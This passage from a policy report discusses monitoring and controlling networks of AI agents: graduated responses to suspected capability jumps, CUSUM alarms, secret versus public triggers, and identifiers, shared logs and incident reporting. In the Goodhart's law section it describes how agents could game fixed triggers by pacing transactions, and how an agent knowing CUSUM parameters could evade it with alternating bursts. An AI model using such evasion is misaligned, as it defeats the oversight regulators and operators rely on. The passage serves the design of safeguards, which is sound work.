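The mildest responses would be higher transaction fees or limits on how often particular agents can act. For a suspected jump in capability, Tomašev and colleagues suggest isolating the agents and capping their resources. In an emergency, the market's operator could disable risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves, or pause all non-essential activity. Agents would resume full operation once someone had identified the cause and, if necessary, contained it.

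Graduated responses make sense because a 15% chance of a threshold crossing can justify a temporary limit but perhaps not a shutdown. The limits should come with a direct test of what the network can do, since slowing it down doesn't reveal that. To stop the network, the operator would have to switch off the agents that set off the alarm and, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, track any work those agents had delegated elsewhere.

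These responses assume that someone runs the market and can enforce its rules. A company can at least limit its own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend hard limits on each agent's action rate, resource use and tool calls, but acknowledge that choosing the limits is difficult.

### Goodhart's law and secret triggers

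Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to game fixed triggers, for example by slowing their transactions just enough to avoid a halt. CUSUM is harder to evade this way. An agent that stayed 2.9 standard deviations above its usual rate would never exceed a fixed limit of three, but a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would raise an alarm at the third observation. An agent that knew k and h could still evade it by alternating bursts with quiet periods.

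Companies can game measurements too. Mehta points to banks that chose favorable assumptions when calculating their own risk. Regulators responded by setting a floor. Under the latest rules, a bank's own model can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Mehta proposes that AI companies publish both their own risk estimates and estimates from a standard method, so outsiders can see any gap.

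Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them over time, as financial auditors do. This would make evasion harder, but it would also make it harder to hold the people who run the alarm to account. If a regulator halted a network on the basis of a secret measure, its owner couldn't easily challenge the decision. The public also couldn't tell whether the regulator had ignored an alarm.

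Mehta prefers a public reference figure. The regulator would keep its discretion but would have to explain its decision in relation to that figure. The two approaches are compatible, because a regulator could publish the capability threshold, the types of indicators, the expected false-alarm rate and the planned responses while keeping the test tasks and exact trigger values secret. An independent auditor could check the secret part, and the regulator could publish old triggers after replacing them.

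### Who can see enough of the network

When a network spans several companies, perhaps no one has the data to run any of these alarms. A developer can see requests to its own models but not to a competitor's. A cloud provider can measure computing power but may not know what the agents are doing with it. Public tool listings help only a little. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, describes its results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents, and it had no data on the context in which agents used the tools.

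| Record | What it would supply | Privacy cost | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Which agents have the same owner | Could link a person's activity across services | Voluntary standards, which many agents don't use |
| Shared logs | Which agents exchanged work, and when | Could expose private messages and trade secrets | No system for monitoring open networks as a whole |
| Incident reports | Similar problems at several companies | Could expose security weaknesses and help governments watch companies | Required for some models in the EU, with a gap in the US |

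Without identifiers, an observer can't tell a growing population from one person with many accounts. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but agents that people run on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Limiting each person to one master credential would prevent much of the fakery, but it would require people to prove who they are.

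Shared logs are useful only if each entry reliably identifies the agent that made it. Partial coverage also leaves large gaps. If each member of a four-agent coalition has a 60% chance of belonging to a company that shares its logs, an investigator would have logs for all four only 13% of the time. If each chance is 90%, that rises to 66%. Reid and colleagues reported in August 2026 that infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents in open environments did not yet exist.

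Incident reports could reveal patterns without continuous access to everyone's logs. In Mehta's proposal, a coordinator would look for the same type of attack succeeding at two or more companies, or for several companies crossing a danger threshold at about the same time. The proposed US coordinators are the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and CAISI, the federal center that evaluates AI. As of July 2026, neither had the authority to require AI incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires serious-incident reports for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but tools that companies build only for internal use remain largely outside formal regulation.

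Mehta also warns that a government could use such a system to spy on companies or coerce them. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, keeping model weights and user data out of the reports, and ending the system unless legislators renew it. Companies could protect logs in a similar way by routinely sharing only identifiers, times and volumes, and releasing the contents of messages only after an alarm. But a single message containing a password would look ordinary in those records, so the regulator would also need to inspect a random sample of messages or accept that the alarm will miss some dangerous exchanges.
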